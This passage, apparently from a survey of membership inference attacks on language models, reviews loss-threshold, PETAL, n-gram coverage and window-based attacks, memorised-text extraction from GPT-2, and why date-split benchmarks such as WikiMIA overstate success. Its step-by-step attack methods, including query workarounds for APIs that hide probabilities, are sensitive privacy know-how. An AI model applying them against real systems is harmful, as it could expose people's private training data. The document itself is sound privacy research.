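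To measure how well the ranking worked, the researchers generated two further sets of 200,000 samples with more variety. For one, they made the sampling very random at first and gradually less so over the first 20 tokens. For the other, they started each sample with five to ten tokens of web text. From the top 1,000 samples in each ranking they chose 100, favouring those ranked highest, and searched the web for exact matches. OpenAI then checked the candidates against the original training data. The table shows how many of each 100 contained memorised text. The last column gives the results when samples are ranked by their best-scoring 50 tokens instead of the whole text.

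| How the samples began | Perplexity of the whole sample | Lowest perplexity of any 50 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Start marker only | 9 | 33 |
| Very random choices at first | 3 | 28 |
| A few tokens of web text | 39 | 58 |

The better results for short stretches fit the phone number example above, since a memorised paragraph in the middle of an ordinary sample barely changes the overall average. The best ranking in the study adjusted perplexity for how much a standard compression program could shrink the text, and 67 of its 100 candidates were memorised. Across all the methods, the researchers found 604 different memorised examples among 1,800 candidates.

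These figures are a kind of precision. They can't be compared with the balanced accuracies or AUCs of earlier sections, because nobody knows how many memorised samples the rankings missed. Memorised text was also unusually hard to distinguish by perplexity in this test. GPT-2 had generated all the candidates by choosing tokens to which it assigned high probability, so even the text it made up had a low loss. An attacker who tests a text from outside the model doesn't face this particular problem, but predictable text written by people causes false positives in the same way.

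### Which models reveal the probabilities?

The loss-threshold attack requires the probability that the model assigns to every token in a text the attacker supplies. Anyone who can download the model's weights can compute these probabilities in one pass. If the model runs only on a company's servers, the attacker depends on what the company's programming interface (API) returns.

Papers use conflicting names for these levels of access. Carlini and colleagues used "black-box" for an attacker who can compute the probability of any sequence but cannot inspect the weights, much as in the classifier game. Niu, Ge and Huang (2026), in *Black-Box Membership Inference via Word-Level Probability Estimation*, call that access "gray-box" and reserve "black-box" for an attacker who receives only generated text. For this text-only setting, He and colleagues use the term "label-only".

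Many interfaces that do return probabilities don't return the ones this attack needs. OpenAI's *Using logprobs* (2023) describes an option that gives the log-probability of each token the model writes, and of a few of the most likely alternatives. It doesn't directly give the probabilities of the tokens in a text the user sends. *Self-Comparison for Dataset-Level Membership Inference in Large (Vision-)Language Models* (2024) gives the example "Today is a sunny and warm day". If the attacker sends "Today is a sunny" and the model continues with "day", the interface may return the probability of "day", but the attacker needs the probability of "and".

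The paper's workaround is to go through the sentence one token at a time. If the model produces the right token, the attacker records its probability. Otherwise the attacker records a fixed low value, adds the right token to the prompt and moves on. The attack needs one query per token instead of one per text, and it can't distinguish a token that the model nearly produced from one to which it gave almost no probability. Seeing several alternatives at each position helps the attacker identify the near misses.

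Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, checked how commonly log-probabilities were available on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to more than 60 providers. Only 23% of the endpoints they could reach returned log-probabilities, and only for the top 5 to 20 tokens. The values also varied when they repeated the same request. For example, GPT-4.1's log-probabilities for a one-letter prompt fluctuated over two weeks, which adds a little noise to any loss computed from them.

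Access to log-probabilities varies by company and release. *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports that Google offered them for Gemini 2.5 Pro but withdrew them from Gemini 3.0 Pro onwards, and that Anthropic has never offered them for Claude. According to O'Reilly's *Don't Blame the Model*, OpenAI stopped providing them for its GPT-5 models. Some versions still provided them when reasoning was switched off, according to a developer's post on OpenAI's forum, *GPT-5.1/5.2*. One reason to withhold them is that a competitor could use them to train a model that imitates the original cheaply.

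### Attacks that use only generated text

An attacker who can't see a model's probabilities can still compare its output with the original text. He and colleagues first tried an older attack that had worked on fine-tuned models (those trained further on a small dataset). It changes some words in the first part of a text and measures how closely the model's continuation still matches the original ending, assuming that predictions for members are more stable. On Pythia-6.9B, an open model trained on the Pile, three versions of this attack had AUCs between 0.49 and 0.51. He and colleagues think that the difference in stability is tiny after so few exposures, and that swapping whole words is too crude to detect it.

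Their own method, PETAL, tries to reconstruct the perplexity. It relies on the tendency of language models to give similar probabilities to words with similar meanings. If a text reads "We all love Donald Duck" and the model continues "We all" with "like", then "love" probably had a fairly high probability too. If the model had written "hate", it would be less likely. The attack works as follows:

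1. The attacker takes an open model as a surrogate, in this case GPT-2 XL. For each position in the text, the attacker gives it the preceding tokens, lets it generate one token and measures how similar in meaning that token is to the real one. The attacker also records the log-probability that the surrogate gave to the real token.
2. The attacker fits a straight line that predicts log-probability from similarity.
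3. The attacker puts the same prefixes to the target model and measures the similarity of its first generated token at each position.
4. The line converts these similarities into estimated log-probabilities, and the attacker computes a perplexity from them and applies a threshold.

At every position, the attack starts again from the true prefix and uses only the first token the model generates, so an error affects only that token. In a longer continuation, errors would build up. If the text begins "Donald Trump" and the model continues "Donald" with "Duck", everything it writes afterwards will be about a cartoon character. Within a text, the correlation between similarity and log-probability averaged 0.765.

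He and colleagues tested PETAL on 32-word passages from WikiMIA, a Wikipedia dataset in which the members are older than the models and the non-members are newer.

| Target model | AUC, real perplexity | AUC, PETAL | True positives at 1% false positives, real perplexity | PETAL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-6.9B | 0.64 | 0.64 | 6.2% | 4.9% |
| OPT-6.7B | 0.61 | 0.62 | 3.4% | 3.1% |
| LLaMA2-13B | 0.58 | 0.58 | 1.3% | 1.6% |
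| Falcon-7B | 0.60 | 0.60 | 1.0% | 2.1% |

PETAL seems to lose almost nothing by going without the probabilities, but part of the close match comes from the way it is built. It fits a new line for each text, and a least-squares line always passes through the averages of the data behind it. The estimated average loss is therefore

surrogate's average loss + slope × (surrogate's average similarity − target's average similarity).

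The first term doesn't involve the target model. If GPT-2 XL predicts a text well, the text's estimated loss starts low before the attacker has queried the target. Texts that are easy for one language model are largely easy for others, so this gives a good estimate of the target's loss, but it isn't evidence about the target's training data. He et al. chose GPT-2 XL partly because its training data left out Wikipedia. The surrogate therefore can't have memorized the passages, though older and newer passages may still differ in difficulty. PETAL also matched the real perplexity less closely on other data. On arXiv papers, its AUC for Pythia-6.9B was 0.58, compared with 0.66 for the real perplexity.

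*The Surprising Effectiveness of Membership Inference with Simple N-Gram Coverage* (Hallinan, Jung and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack that compares text instead of estimating probabilities. The attacker gives the model the first half of a passage, has it write the rest 50 or 100 times, and compares each attempt with the real ending. The main measure, coverage, is the share of the real ending's words that fall in runs also found in the model's version, counting only runs of at least a minimum length. Suppose the real ending is "the old bridge collapsed during the storm on Tuesday night" and the model writes "the old bridge collapsed last winter after the storm on Monday". With a minimum run of three words, "the old bridge collapsed" and "the storm on" both count, so the coverage is 7 words out of 10. The attacker combines the scores from all the attempts, for instance by taking the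 highest, and answers "member" if the result is above a threshold.

This conflicts with He and colleagues' view that only the first generated token is useful. They compared whole continuations from Pythia-2.8B with the true endings and found no notable gap between members and non-members. The number of continuations generated per text may explain part of the disagreement. A memorised ending might appear in only one continuation out of fifty, and taking the highest score would catch it. In tests on GPT-3.5, Hallinan and colleagues found that the attack kept improving as they generated more continuations.

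They compared coverage with the loss threshold on open LLaMA models. They also ran coverage on closed OpenAI models, where nobody outside the company could compute the loss. WikiMIA-24 is a version of WikiMIA with newer non-members. For each article, the "Hard" set uses a version from before 2017 as the member and a version from 2024 or later as the non-member.

| Target model | Test set | AUC, coverage | AUC, loss |
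|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-65B | WikiMIA | 0.65 | 0.68 |
| LLaMA-65B | WikiMIA-24 | 0.64 | 0.74 |
| LLaMA-65B | Hard | 0.64 | 0.57 |
| GPT-4o | WikiMIA-24 | 0.83 | – |
| GPT-4o | Hard | 0.55 | – |

Coverage beat the loss threshold only on the Hard set, where it did so for all four sizes of LLaMA. This could be because exact reproduction raises the coverage score regardless of how predictable the rest of the passage is. GPT-4o's score fell from 0.83 to 0.55 on the Hard set, which largely removes differences in topic and date between the old and new articles. This suggests that much of the higher score came from those differences.

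A third approach estimates the probabilities by repeated sampling. Yi and Li give the model the true text up to a certain word, ask for the next word many times and count how often the right one appears. If it appears in 10 of 100 samples, its estimated probability is 0.1 and its loss is 2.30. But with only ten samples, a word with a probability of 0.01 will fail to appear about 90% of the time, which gives an estimate of zero and an infinite loss. Yi and Li therefore offer a version that gives partial credit for words of similar meaning. Niu and colleagues do the same but take the logarithm of each word's estimate before averaging, so their score is closer to a real average loss.

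Both methods also compare a passage's scores with and without other texts in front of it, so their results don't measure the estimated loss alone. With ten samples per word, Niu and colleagues' attack had an AUC of 0.66 on Claude 4.5 Haiku and 0.78 on Gemini 2.5 Flash. It scores each passage three times with different text in front, or about 960 queries for 32 words. The test set had only 120 members and 120 non-members before the researchers set some aside as prefixes. The members were about events added to Wikipedia in 2015 and 2016 and the non-members about events added in 2025, so here too the attack could have benefited from the difference in dates.

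## How well does it work on language models, and what decides it?

On pretrained language models, the loss threshold is usually about as good as guessing. Duan and colleagues found this in 2024 when they tested it and four other attacks on the Pythia models, which have up to 12 billion weights. Pythia suits these tests because its developer, EleutherAI, published the training data, the order in which the models trained on it, and checkpoints (copies of the weights saved during training).

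The members came from the Pile's training split and the non-members from its held-out test split. For each of seven text sources, the researchers sampled 1,000 members and 1,000 non-members, and for the Pile as a whole they sampled 10,000 of each. They used at most the first 200 words of each document. The table gives the loss threshold's AUC on the smallest and largest models trained on a deduplicated Pile, which leaves out repeated documents.

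| Source of text | AUC, 70M model | AUC, 12B model |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 0.503 | 0.516 |
| Pile-CC (web pages) | 0.494 | 0.516 |
| PubMed Central (biomedical papers) | 0.502 | 0.506 |
| ArXiv (research papers) | 0.506 | 0.527 |
| HackerNews (online discussions) | 0.494 | 0.518 |
| DM Mathematics (maths problems) | 0.492 | 0.485 |
| GitHub (code) | 0.629 | 0.678 |
| Whole Pile | 0.503 | 0.513 |

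With 1,000 texts on each side, the AUC of an attack that guesses at random has a standard error of about 0.013. The 12B model's results on Wikipedia and DM Mathematics, one above 0.5 and the other below, are therefore compatible with chance. For the whole Pile, with ten times as many texts, the standard error is about 0.004, so the AUC of 0.513 is unlikely to be due to chance. The GitHub files in the Pile may account for part of the excess over 0.5, though. At a false-positive rate of 1%, the attack on the 6.9B model found 12.9% of the GitHub members but no more than 1% of the members from any other single source.

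Even a held-out set can differ slightly from the training data. On OLMo 7B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, Duan and colleagues measured an AUC of 0.463 on Reddit posts, nearly three standard errors below the 0.5 expected from guessing. Training on a post shouldn't raise its loss, so the held-out posts were probably a little easier to predict in the first place.

Wang and colleagues avoid this problem by using a checkpoint from shortly before the end of the first pass over the data. Texts the model had already trained on are members, and texts still to come are non-members. The developers had shuffled all the texts beforehand, so the two groups differ only by chance. To check this, the researchers ran blind baselines, classifiers that guess membership from the text alone. These had AUCs between 0.490 and 0.505. The loss threshold scored 0.505 on OLMo 7B, similar to its results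 on Pythia in the same benchmark.

### Why GitHub looked easier

Duan and colleagues think the attack does better on code because of how they chose the non-members, not because code is easier to attack. Before sampling non-members, they discarded every test document that shared more than 80% of its 13-word sequences with the training data. Copyright notices, function definitions and HTML tags recur across code files, so only a small share of the GitHub files remained, and those were unusual. One is a news article in Burmese, from a Google repository of language resources. A model is likely to predict such a file badly for reasons unrelated to membership, and the attack then correctly labels it a non-member.

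The smallest model's result supports this explanation. A model with 70 million weights can memorise little, yet the attack's AUC against it was 0.629 on GitHub, compared with at most 0.506 on every other source.

Wang and colleagues explain why a filter applied only to the test split generally makes it differ from the training split. Suppose a collection contains two copies of a rare document. If both land in the training split, deduplication removes one. If both land in the test split, a filter that only compares test documents with training documents keeps both. Rare documents therefore become more common among the non-members. Wang and colleagues cite Meeus and colleagues, who found that on some test sets filtered this way, a classifier that uses only word counts, and not the language model, reaches an AUC of up to 0.86.

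### A small signal and a large spread

A short calculation shows how training can leave a mark on every member and still give an AUC close to 0.5. Assume that the average losses of members and of non-members follow bell curves with the same standard deviation σ, and that training has lowered the members' mean by δ. If we pick one text from each group, the non-member's loss minus the member's loss has a mean of δ and a standard deviation of σ√2. The AUC is the chance that this difference is positive:

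AUC = Φ(δ / (σ√2)),

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z.

Suppose, for illustration, that membership lowers a text's average loss by δ = 0.02, and that loss varies across texts with a standard deviation of σ = 0.5. The AUC is then Φ(0.028), or about 0.51. Membership would lower a text's perplexity from 10 to 9.8, while a difference of one standard deviation between texts would raise it from 10 to 16.5. An experimenter would need more than 5,000 members and as many non-members for this AUC to be two standard errors above that of random guessing.

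If the spread were only 0.05, the same δ of 0.02 would give an AUC of Φ(0.283), or about 0.61. At a false-positive rate of 1%, the attack would find 2.7% of the members instead of 1.1%. It would improve because the background variation is smaller, even though the model has memorised no more than before.

An attacker can't change δ, because training has fixed it. Difficulty calibration is meant to reduce σ. The developer's choices about data and training mostly affect δ.

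### What keeps the signal small

The amount of training data may be one factor. Duan and colleagues tested this by running the attack on Pythia's checkpoints. For each checkpoint, they took the members from the last 100 training steps, so that the model had always seen them equally recently, and they used the same non-members throughout. For most model sizes, the AUC started near 0.5, rose sharply within a few thousand steps and then declined over the rest of the pass through the data. The 2.8B model stayed near 0.5 throughout, which they couldn't explain.

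They think a model overfits early on, when it has seen little data for its size, and generalizes better later. After 5,000 steps, the 12B model had trained on about 10 billion tokens, less than one per weight. By step 99,000, it had trained on about 17 per weight. But the checkpoints also differ in other ways. Developers usually lower the learning rate during training, so a late batch changes the weights less than an early one, and that alone could shrink the signal.

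Ilić, Stanojević and Cvejoski varied the amount of training data directly in *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Fine-Tuned Autoregressive Language Models* (2026). They fine-tuned Qwen-2.5-1.5B, a small open model, on Wikipedia passages, making three passes over the data each time. The loss threshold's AUC was 0.583 with 10,000 training passages, 0.562 with 50,000 and 0.542 with 250,000. By the formula above, 25 times as much data halved the ratio of δ to σ. The decline is fairly slow, but a pretraining collection is several orders of magnitude larger still.

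The number of passes over the training data also seems to matter. Duan and colleagues attacked models from Datablations, a project on training when data is scarce. Each model had 2.8 billion weights and trained on 55 billion tokens in total. Some models made a single pass over 55 billion different tokens, and others repeated a smaller set up to 14 times. The AUC rose roughly linearly with the number of passes. But a model that made 14 passes trained on only about 4 billion different tokens, so the experiment can't separate the effect of repetition from the effect of having less data.

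More passes over the training data don't always help the attacker. In tests on SILO, another open model, the AUC for HackerNews rose over the first few passes and then levelled off or fell, while the AUC for DM Mathematics fell with more passes. Both sources made up only a small part of SILO's training data, and Duan and colleagues suspect that the model used its limited capacity on the larger sources.

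The loss threshold did no better than guessing on the GPT-2 model that Carlini and colleagues trained on WikiText-103, even after 20 passes. Ilić and colleagues fine-tuned the same small size of GPT-2 on text from the same collection, and the AUC was 0.725 after at most three passes. They used 10,000 passages, while Carlini and colleagues used half a million sentences, and the smaller set would make δ larger. Every passage was also exactly 128 tokens long, which probably made σ smaller, because single sentences vary more in difficulty than longer passages do.

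Later training can also weaken the signal. Duan and colleagues tested one late checkpoint of the 12B model on members from different points in its training. The AUC was highest for members from the most recent steps and declined to a plateau for older ones.

Duplicates have the opposite effect, since a model sees a document five times in a single pass if the collection contains five copies. On the 12B model trained on the original Pile, the loss threshold had an AUC of 0.535 for Wikipedia and 0.740 for GitHub, compared with 0.516 and 0.678 on the model trained on the deduplicated Pile. For web pages, the AUC was slightly lower with duplicates (0.511) than without them (0.516). Deduplication probably protects members a little, but for ordinary prose the difference is about the size of the measurement error.

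### Overlap, and what counts as a member

As described in the previous section, 32.5% of the seven-word sequences in unseen Wikipedia text appear in the training data. This overlap may also keep the signal small, because training on the shared phrases lowers the loss on non-members too, which narrows the gap between them and members.

To see how much this matters, Duan and colleagues repeated their test using only non-members that shared at most 20% of their seven-word sequences with the training data. The table shows the AUC on the 12B model before and after this change. The last two columns are for an attack that subtracts the loss of a reference model, StableLM-Base-Alpha-3B-v2.

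| Source | Loss threshold, all non-members | Loss threshold, low overlap only | Reference model, all non-members | Reference model, low overlap only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 0.516 | 0.666 | 0.579 | 0.677 |
| Pile-CC | 0.516 | 0.574 | 0.582 | 0.644 |
| PubMed Central | 0.506 | 0.780 | 0.559 | 0.595 |
| ArXiv | 0.527 | 0.787 | 0.555 | 0.715 |
| GitHub | 0.678 | 0.878 | 0.559 | 0.615 |

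For Wikipedia, the gap between members and non-members, measured in standard deviations, is about ten times as large after filtering. The target model is the same, however, so it has not memorised any more text. The filter selects the non-members least like the training text, and many of these would be hard for any language model to predict. The reference model's results show this clearly for PubMed Central, where correcting for difficulty removes most of the improvement. On ArXiv, a substantial part of the improvement remains after the correction.

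So the experiment shows that overlap and AUC are related, but not that overlap hides membership. Duan and colleagues warn researchers not to build test sets this way, because it departs from the membership game. An attacker can then win by detecting whether a text resembles the training data, without determining whether the model trained on it. Choosing non-members written after the model's training data was collected has a similar effect.

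Near-copies of members raise the opposite difficulty. Duan and colleagues took member texts from Wikipedia and ArXiv and replaced 1, 10 or 25 tokens with random ones. With cut-offs set to wrongly flag 1%, 5% or 10% of ordinary non-members, the loss threshold flagged none of the altered texts, even those with a single changed token. These rejections are correct by the usual definition, but they do little to reassure anyone worried about a leak.

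The result is less dramatic than it sounds, because the attack also misses most unaltered members at these cut-offs. On the 12B model, it finds only 0.7% of Wikipedia members at the strictest cut-off. The zero at the loosest cut-off is still surprising. If the model gives a random token a probability of one in a million, that token has a loss of 13.8 and raises the average over 250 tokens by about 0.06. That is enough to hide a small membership signal, but not to push every text past the cut-off. The random token presumably also makes the tokens after it harder to predict, but this seems unlikely to explain the whole effect.

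Replacing words with others of similar meaning is a milder change. When Duan and colleagues changed 5% of the tokens this way, the loss threshold flagged about 2.5% of the altered texts at the loosest cut-off. When GPT-4 paraphrased whole passages, the threshold flagged 0.5% of those from ArXiv and 0.2% of those from Wikipedia.

Duan and colleagues suggest a version of the membership inference game in which a text counts as a member if it is close enough in meaning to something in the training data. They give the example of a confidential note that reads "Product launch in Q2, 2025". A competitor would be just as pleased to learn that the model had trained on "Q2 2025 release", though the two share hardly any wording. Standard differential privacy doesn't automatically cover this case, because it limits the influence of individual records, and the reworded text isn't one of those records.

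A looser definition of membership is harder to apply, because someone has to decide how close a match must be, and two people can write nearly the same sentence about a public fact without either copying the other. The exact document is still a sensible unit for a patient's record or a licensed book. For a trade secret or the answer to a test question, the information matters more than the wording, and a low score from the loss threshold is weak evidence about whether the model has learned that information.

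### Fine-tuned models

Fine-tuning removes most of the obstacles described above. The dataset is small, training usually passes over it several times, and no training on other text follows. The data may also be more sensitive, since companies fine-tune models on their own documents.

Ilić and colleagues fine-tuned several models on 10,000 passages each, for up to three passes, and kept the checkpoint with the lowest loss on a separate validation set. They updated all the weights of GPT-2. For Llama-2 7B they used LoRA, which needs less computation because it trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. AG News and XSum are collections of news text. "Base model subtracted" means that the attacker subtracts the target's average loss from the average loss of the same model before fine-tuning. EZ is the paper's own score, explained below.

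| Data | Model | AUC, loss threshold | AUC, base model subtracted | AUC, EZ | True positives at 1% false positives, loss threshold | EZ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WikiText | GPT-2 | 0.725 | 0.810 | 0.984 | 4.1% | 66.3% |
| WikiText | Llama-2 | 0.553 | 0.623 | 0.771 | 1.7% | 9.4% |
| AG News | GPT-2 | 0.742 | 0.773 | 0.950 | 2.0% | 39.4% |
| AG News | Llama-2 | 0.691 | 0.844 | 0.961 | 1.6% | 46.7% |
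| XSum | GPT-2 | 0.742 | 0.961 | 0.993 | 5.5% | 82.6% |
| XSum | Llama-2 | 0.579 | 0.799 | 0.840 | 1.9% | 17.6% |

The loss threshold is clearly better than guessing on all six models, and on fully fine-tuned GPT-2 it does about as well as on a moderately overfitted image classifier. But it can identify few members confidently, finding at most 5.5% of them at a false-positive rate of 1%. Newer models give similar results. On Qwen3-14B, fine-tuned with LoRA, the AUC was 0.645 for emails from the energy company Enron and 0.552 for biomedical abstracts.

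The EZ score (for "error zone") uses the two models' predictions token by token:

1. The attacker computes the log-probability of every token in the text under the fine-tuned model and under the base model.
2. The attacker keeps only the error positions, where the fine-tuned model's most likely token is not the one that actually comes next.
3. At these positions, the attacker adds up all the increases in log-probability that fine-tuning has caused, and separately all the decreases.
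4. The score is the total increase divided by the total decrease, and a high score indicates a member.

For example, if fine-tuning changed the log-probabilities at four error positions by +0.6, +0.3, −0.2 and −0.1, the score would be 0.9/0.3 = 3.

The reason for looking at errors is that training pushes hardest on correct tokens to which the model gives a low probability. A model computes a raw score for each possible next token and converts the scores into probabilities. A training step raises the correct token's raw score in proportion to 1 − p, where p is the token's current probability. The push is 19 times as strong when p is 0.05 as when it is 0.95, but the token may still rank below another candidate, so the model repeats its mistake with slightly better odds for the right answer. On WikiText with GPT-2, fine-tuning moved the correct token up the model's ranking at 69% of error positions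 in members and 52% in non-members. Where the model's first choice was right, the figures were 32% and 28%.

Most of the EZ score's value comes from the choice of positions. In a smaller test, its AUC was 0.895 at error positions and 0.797 at the others. The share of error positions at which the probability rose did slightly better, with an AUC of 0.904. In the same experiment, the attack worked on a small dataset after little repetition. The EZ score's AUC on GPT-2 XL was already 0.895 after a single pass over the data, and it was 0.957 after three.

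LoRA appears to protect members strongly in small models. On XSum, the EZ score's AUC for GPT-2 was 0.993 after full fine-tuning and 0.553 after LoRA. For Llama-2 the drop was smaller, from 0.999 to 0.840. But both methods used the same learning rate, and LoRA often needs a higher one. Part of the protection may therefore come from the model learning less from the data.

Chen, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Window-based Membership Inference Attacks Against Fine-tuned Large Language Models*, also compare a fine-tuned model with its base, but look for the signal in short runs of tokens. They fine-tuned Pythia-2.8B on 10,000 texts at a time. The table gives results for three parts of Cosmopedia, a collection of texts written by a language model.

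| Data | AUC, loss threshold | AUC, base model subtracted | AUC, windows | True positives at 1% false positives, loss threshold | Windows |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Khan Academy | 0.568 | 0.692 | 0.837 | 1.7% | 14.6% |
| Stanford | 0.590 | 0.742 | 0.854 | 2.3% | 19.4% |
| Stories | 0.587 | 0.719 | 0.808 | 2.0% | 16.0% |

On three other parts of the collection, the loss threshold's AUC was between 0.553 and 0.592. A blind baseline scored about 0.50 on all six parts, so the attacks weren't exploiting a difference between the two sets of texts.

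The calculation above can be applied to the Khan Academy texts. Fine-tuning lowered the average loss per token by 0.393 on members and by 0.331 on non-members, so membership itself accounted for about 0.062. With the loss threshold's AUC of 0.568, the formula gives a spread between texts of roughly 0.26. Subtracting the base model's loss raises the AUC to 0.692, which corresponds to a spread of about 0.09. Both estimates rely on the bell-curve assumption, but they show that the AUC improves because subtraction removes about two thirds of the spread while leaving the membership signal the same size.

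In the window method, the attacker takes every run of a fixed number of consecutive tokens, such as four, and checks whether the fine-tuned model's total loss is lower than the base model's. The score is the share of runs where it is lower, averaged over several window lengths from two to 40 tokens. All such runs count equally, however large the drop in loss.

Ignoring the size of a drop helps because the largest drops are poor evidence of membership. They tend to occur on terms that are common throughout the fine-tuning data, so non-members show these drops too. In a text of 512 tokens, four such tokens with a drop of 8 each would change the average by 0.0625, as much as membership does. Chen and colleagues found the clearest difference between members and non-members among tokens that the fine-tuned model predicts worse than the base model did. Predictions of those tokens had worsened less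 for members. This fits Ilić and colleagues' finding that a model's mistakes are more revealing than its successes.

The attack's performance depends heavily on window length. On the Khan Academy texts, the AUC was 0.834 with four-token windows alone but 0.702 with 32-token windows, hardly better than subtracting the two models' averages over the whole text.

The two papers tested different models and data, so their figures don't show which score is better. Both scores require the base model, which an attacker often has when a company has fine-tuned an open one. A model trained from scratch has no base model, and Ilić and colleagues regard attacks on pretraining data as an open problem for their method.

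### Between pretraining and fine-tuning

Developers now often train a model in three stages: pretraining on a very broad collection of data, mid-training on a smaller, more selective collection, and post-training on instructions, conversations and problems with checkable answers. *OLMo-Detect* (Shi, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) tested attacks on data from each stage of OLMo 2, an open family of models with up to 32 billion weights. The table gives the loss threshold's AUC.

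| Model size | Pretraining data | Mid-training data | Post-training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | 0.54 | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| 7B | 0.55 | 0.72 | 0.68 |
| 13B | 0.56 | 0.79 | 0.66 |
| 32B | 0.58 | 0.80 | 0.68 |

The pretraining figures are higher than the 0.505 that Wang and colleagues measured on an earlier OLMo model. Part of the difference may come from how Shi and colleagues chose their non-members. They kept only texts that shared less than 20% of their 13-word sequences with the training data, and the average overlap was about 5%. They then selected members to match the non-members in word frequencies and, where possible, in date and quality. A blind baseline that counts words had an AUC of 0.50, so the matching worked for vocabulary. But such a baseline ignores word order, so it can't detect that the non-members' phrasing was less familiar than that of typical unseen text. Duan and colleagues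 warned about this kind of selection, although the matching should reduce its effect here.

The samples were also small, with between 113 and 1,040 members from each source. The standard error of the average over the four pretraining sources is a little under 0.02, so the 1B model's 0.54 is only just distinguishable from guessing. The mid-training results are easily distinguishable from guessing.

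Shi and colleagues attribute the high mid-training scores to the type of data rather than the stage itself. The mid-training tests used posts from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange and school maths problems from GSM8K, and curated mathematics was much easier to detect than anything else. But on the Pile's DM Mathematics, the loss threshold did no better than guessing. GSM8K is a small set, and versions of its problems also appear in OLMo 2's post-training data, so the models may have trained on some of them more than once. This repetition could explain part of the apparent effect of subject matter.

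## Do high scores on language models show membership?

On the Pile's own random split, the loss-threshold attack does little better than guessing. Yet many papers report AUCs of 0.7 to 0.9 for membership inference attacks on pretrained language models. Most of these papers test models whose developers never released a held-out set, so the researchers collected their own non-members, usually selecting them by date.

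### Test sets split by date

A model can't have trained on an article written after its training data was collected. WikiMIA, which Weijia Shi and colleagues released in 2023, applies this fact to short excerpts from Wikipedia pages about events. The members come from pages dated before 2017 and the non-members from pages dated after the start of 2023, so the set suits any language model trained between those dates. The same team's BookMIA compares excerpts from books that GPT-3 had memorised with excerpts from books first published in 2023 or later.

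An attack called Min-K% averages the loss over only the least probable tokens. Its AUC was 0.74 for LLaMA-30B on WikiMIA and 0.88 for GPT-3 on BookMIA. In *SoK: Membership Inference Attacks on LLMs are Rushing Nowhere*, Meeus and colleagues counted at least ten later attacks that relied on these datasets or similar ones.

The labels in such a test set are probably right, but the two groups also differ in age. A page about an event in 2023 mentions people, products and dates that were not in an older model's training data, so the model predicts it badly. A page about an event in 2014 covers topics that many other training documents also cover, and the model would probably predict it fairly well even if the developer had left that page out. A low loss may therefore only indicate that a text is old.

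### One model, two sets of non-members

Duan and colleagues tested this by changing the non-members and keeping the models the same. The members were again Wikipedia articles from the Pile, taken from a copy of Wikipedia made before March 2020. One set of non-members came from the Pile's held-out articles, and the other from articles created in August 2023 or later. The table gives the AUC of the loss threshold and of the attack that subtracts a reference model's loss.

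| Pythia model | Loss, same-period non-members | Loss, later non-members | Reference, same-period | Reference, later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 160M | 0.504 | 0.643 | 0.515 | 0.602 |
| 1.4B | 0.510 | 0.653 | 0.544 | 0.705 |
| 2.8B | 0.516 | 0.667 | 0.565 | 0.754 |
| 6.9B | 0.514 | 0.675 | 0.571 | 0.788 |
| 12B | 0.516 | 0.680 | 0.579 | 0.796 |

On the 12B model, the loss threshold scores 0.680 when the non-members are later articles and 0.516 when they come from the same period as the members. By the bell-curve formula from the previous section, the gap between members and non-members is nearly 12 times as large with the later articles, although the model has memorised exactly as much. With the later articles, the attack scores 0.643 even on the 160M model, which shows almost no sign of membership when the articles come from the same period.

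Subtracting a reference model's loss makes the problem worse here, although it should correct for difficulty. Duan and colleagues suggest this happens because their reference model, StableLM, was trained on more recent data than Pythia, including a March 2023 copy of Wikipedia. StableLM therefore predicts new articles better than Pythia does, and the difference between the two models' losses becomes a good indicator of a text's date.

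An attacker who sets the loss cut-off with texts written later than the members will also underestimate the rate of false accusations. When Duan and colleagues chose a cut-off that flagged 1% of later Wikipedia articles, it flagged 9.8% of the non-members from the same period as the members. A cut-off chosen to flag 10% of the later articles flagged 30% of those non-members.

Even a short time gap between members and non-members can make results misleading. A cut-off set using arXiv papers from August 2020, just after the Pile's collection ended, was meant to flag 1% of non-members but flagged 3.2% of those from the original period. The attacks' AUC rose from 0.723 with non-members from August 2020 to 0.795 with non-members from June 2023. The share of seven-word sequences that these papers had in common with the training data fell only from 22.7% to 20.5%, so new topics and terms probably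 explain more of the rise in AUC than the change in overlap does.

Duan and colleagues couldn't reproduce the earlier papers' tests exactly, so they don't claim that dates explain all of those scores. They also point out that recognising text newer than the training data is a realistic task, though it isn't membership inference.

### Guessing membership without the model

Two teams ran blind baselines on these test sets. Meeus and colleagues trained a bag-of-words classifier, which uses only word counts, on 80% of a labeled test set and tested it on the other 20%.

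| Test set | AUC from words alone | Some of the most useful words |
|---|---|---|
| WikiMIA, 32 tokens | 0.988 | 2014, 2022, 2023 |
| WikiMIA, 128 tokens | 0.994 | 2014, 2022, 2023, was |
| BookMIA | 0.937 | didn, wasn, upon |
| Project Gutenberg, whole books | 0.997 | gutenberg, ebook, online |
| Project Gutenberg, middle 80% | 0.889 | colored, mediæval |
| ArXiv, full papers | 0.690 | 2007, 2010, prove |
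| ArXivMIA, abstracts | 0.596 | training, github |
| StackMIA, Stack Exchange posts | 0.612 | magnetic, people, surface |

On WikiMIA the classifier mostly detects the year. The Gutenberg results are more instructive, because Meeus and colleagues had built that set for an earlier paper and had tried to make it fair. All the books dated from 1850 to 1910, with similar publication years in both groups, but Project Gutenberg, a free online library, had put the two groups online at different times. The library's standard notices had changed over the years, so the classifier could use them to tell the groups apart. After the researchers cut the first and last tenth of each book, the classifier still reached 0.889, helped by old-fashioned formatting and by racist terms that were less common in the more recent uploads.

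On the Pile's random split, the same classifier scored between 0.48 and 0.55, as expected if the groups differ only by chance. It scored 0.679 on the GitHub files that Duan and colleagues had filtered for overlap. On those files, the loss threshold had an unusually high AUC of 0.678 against the 12B model.

Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024), in *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*, compared this kind of guessing with the best published attack on each of eight test sets. Besides a bag-of-words classifier, they used two simpler methods. One extracts the dates in a text and classifies the text as a member if they all fall before a cutoff. The other searches part of the data for words or phrases that occur in many members and few non-members, then classifies any new text that contains one as a member.

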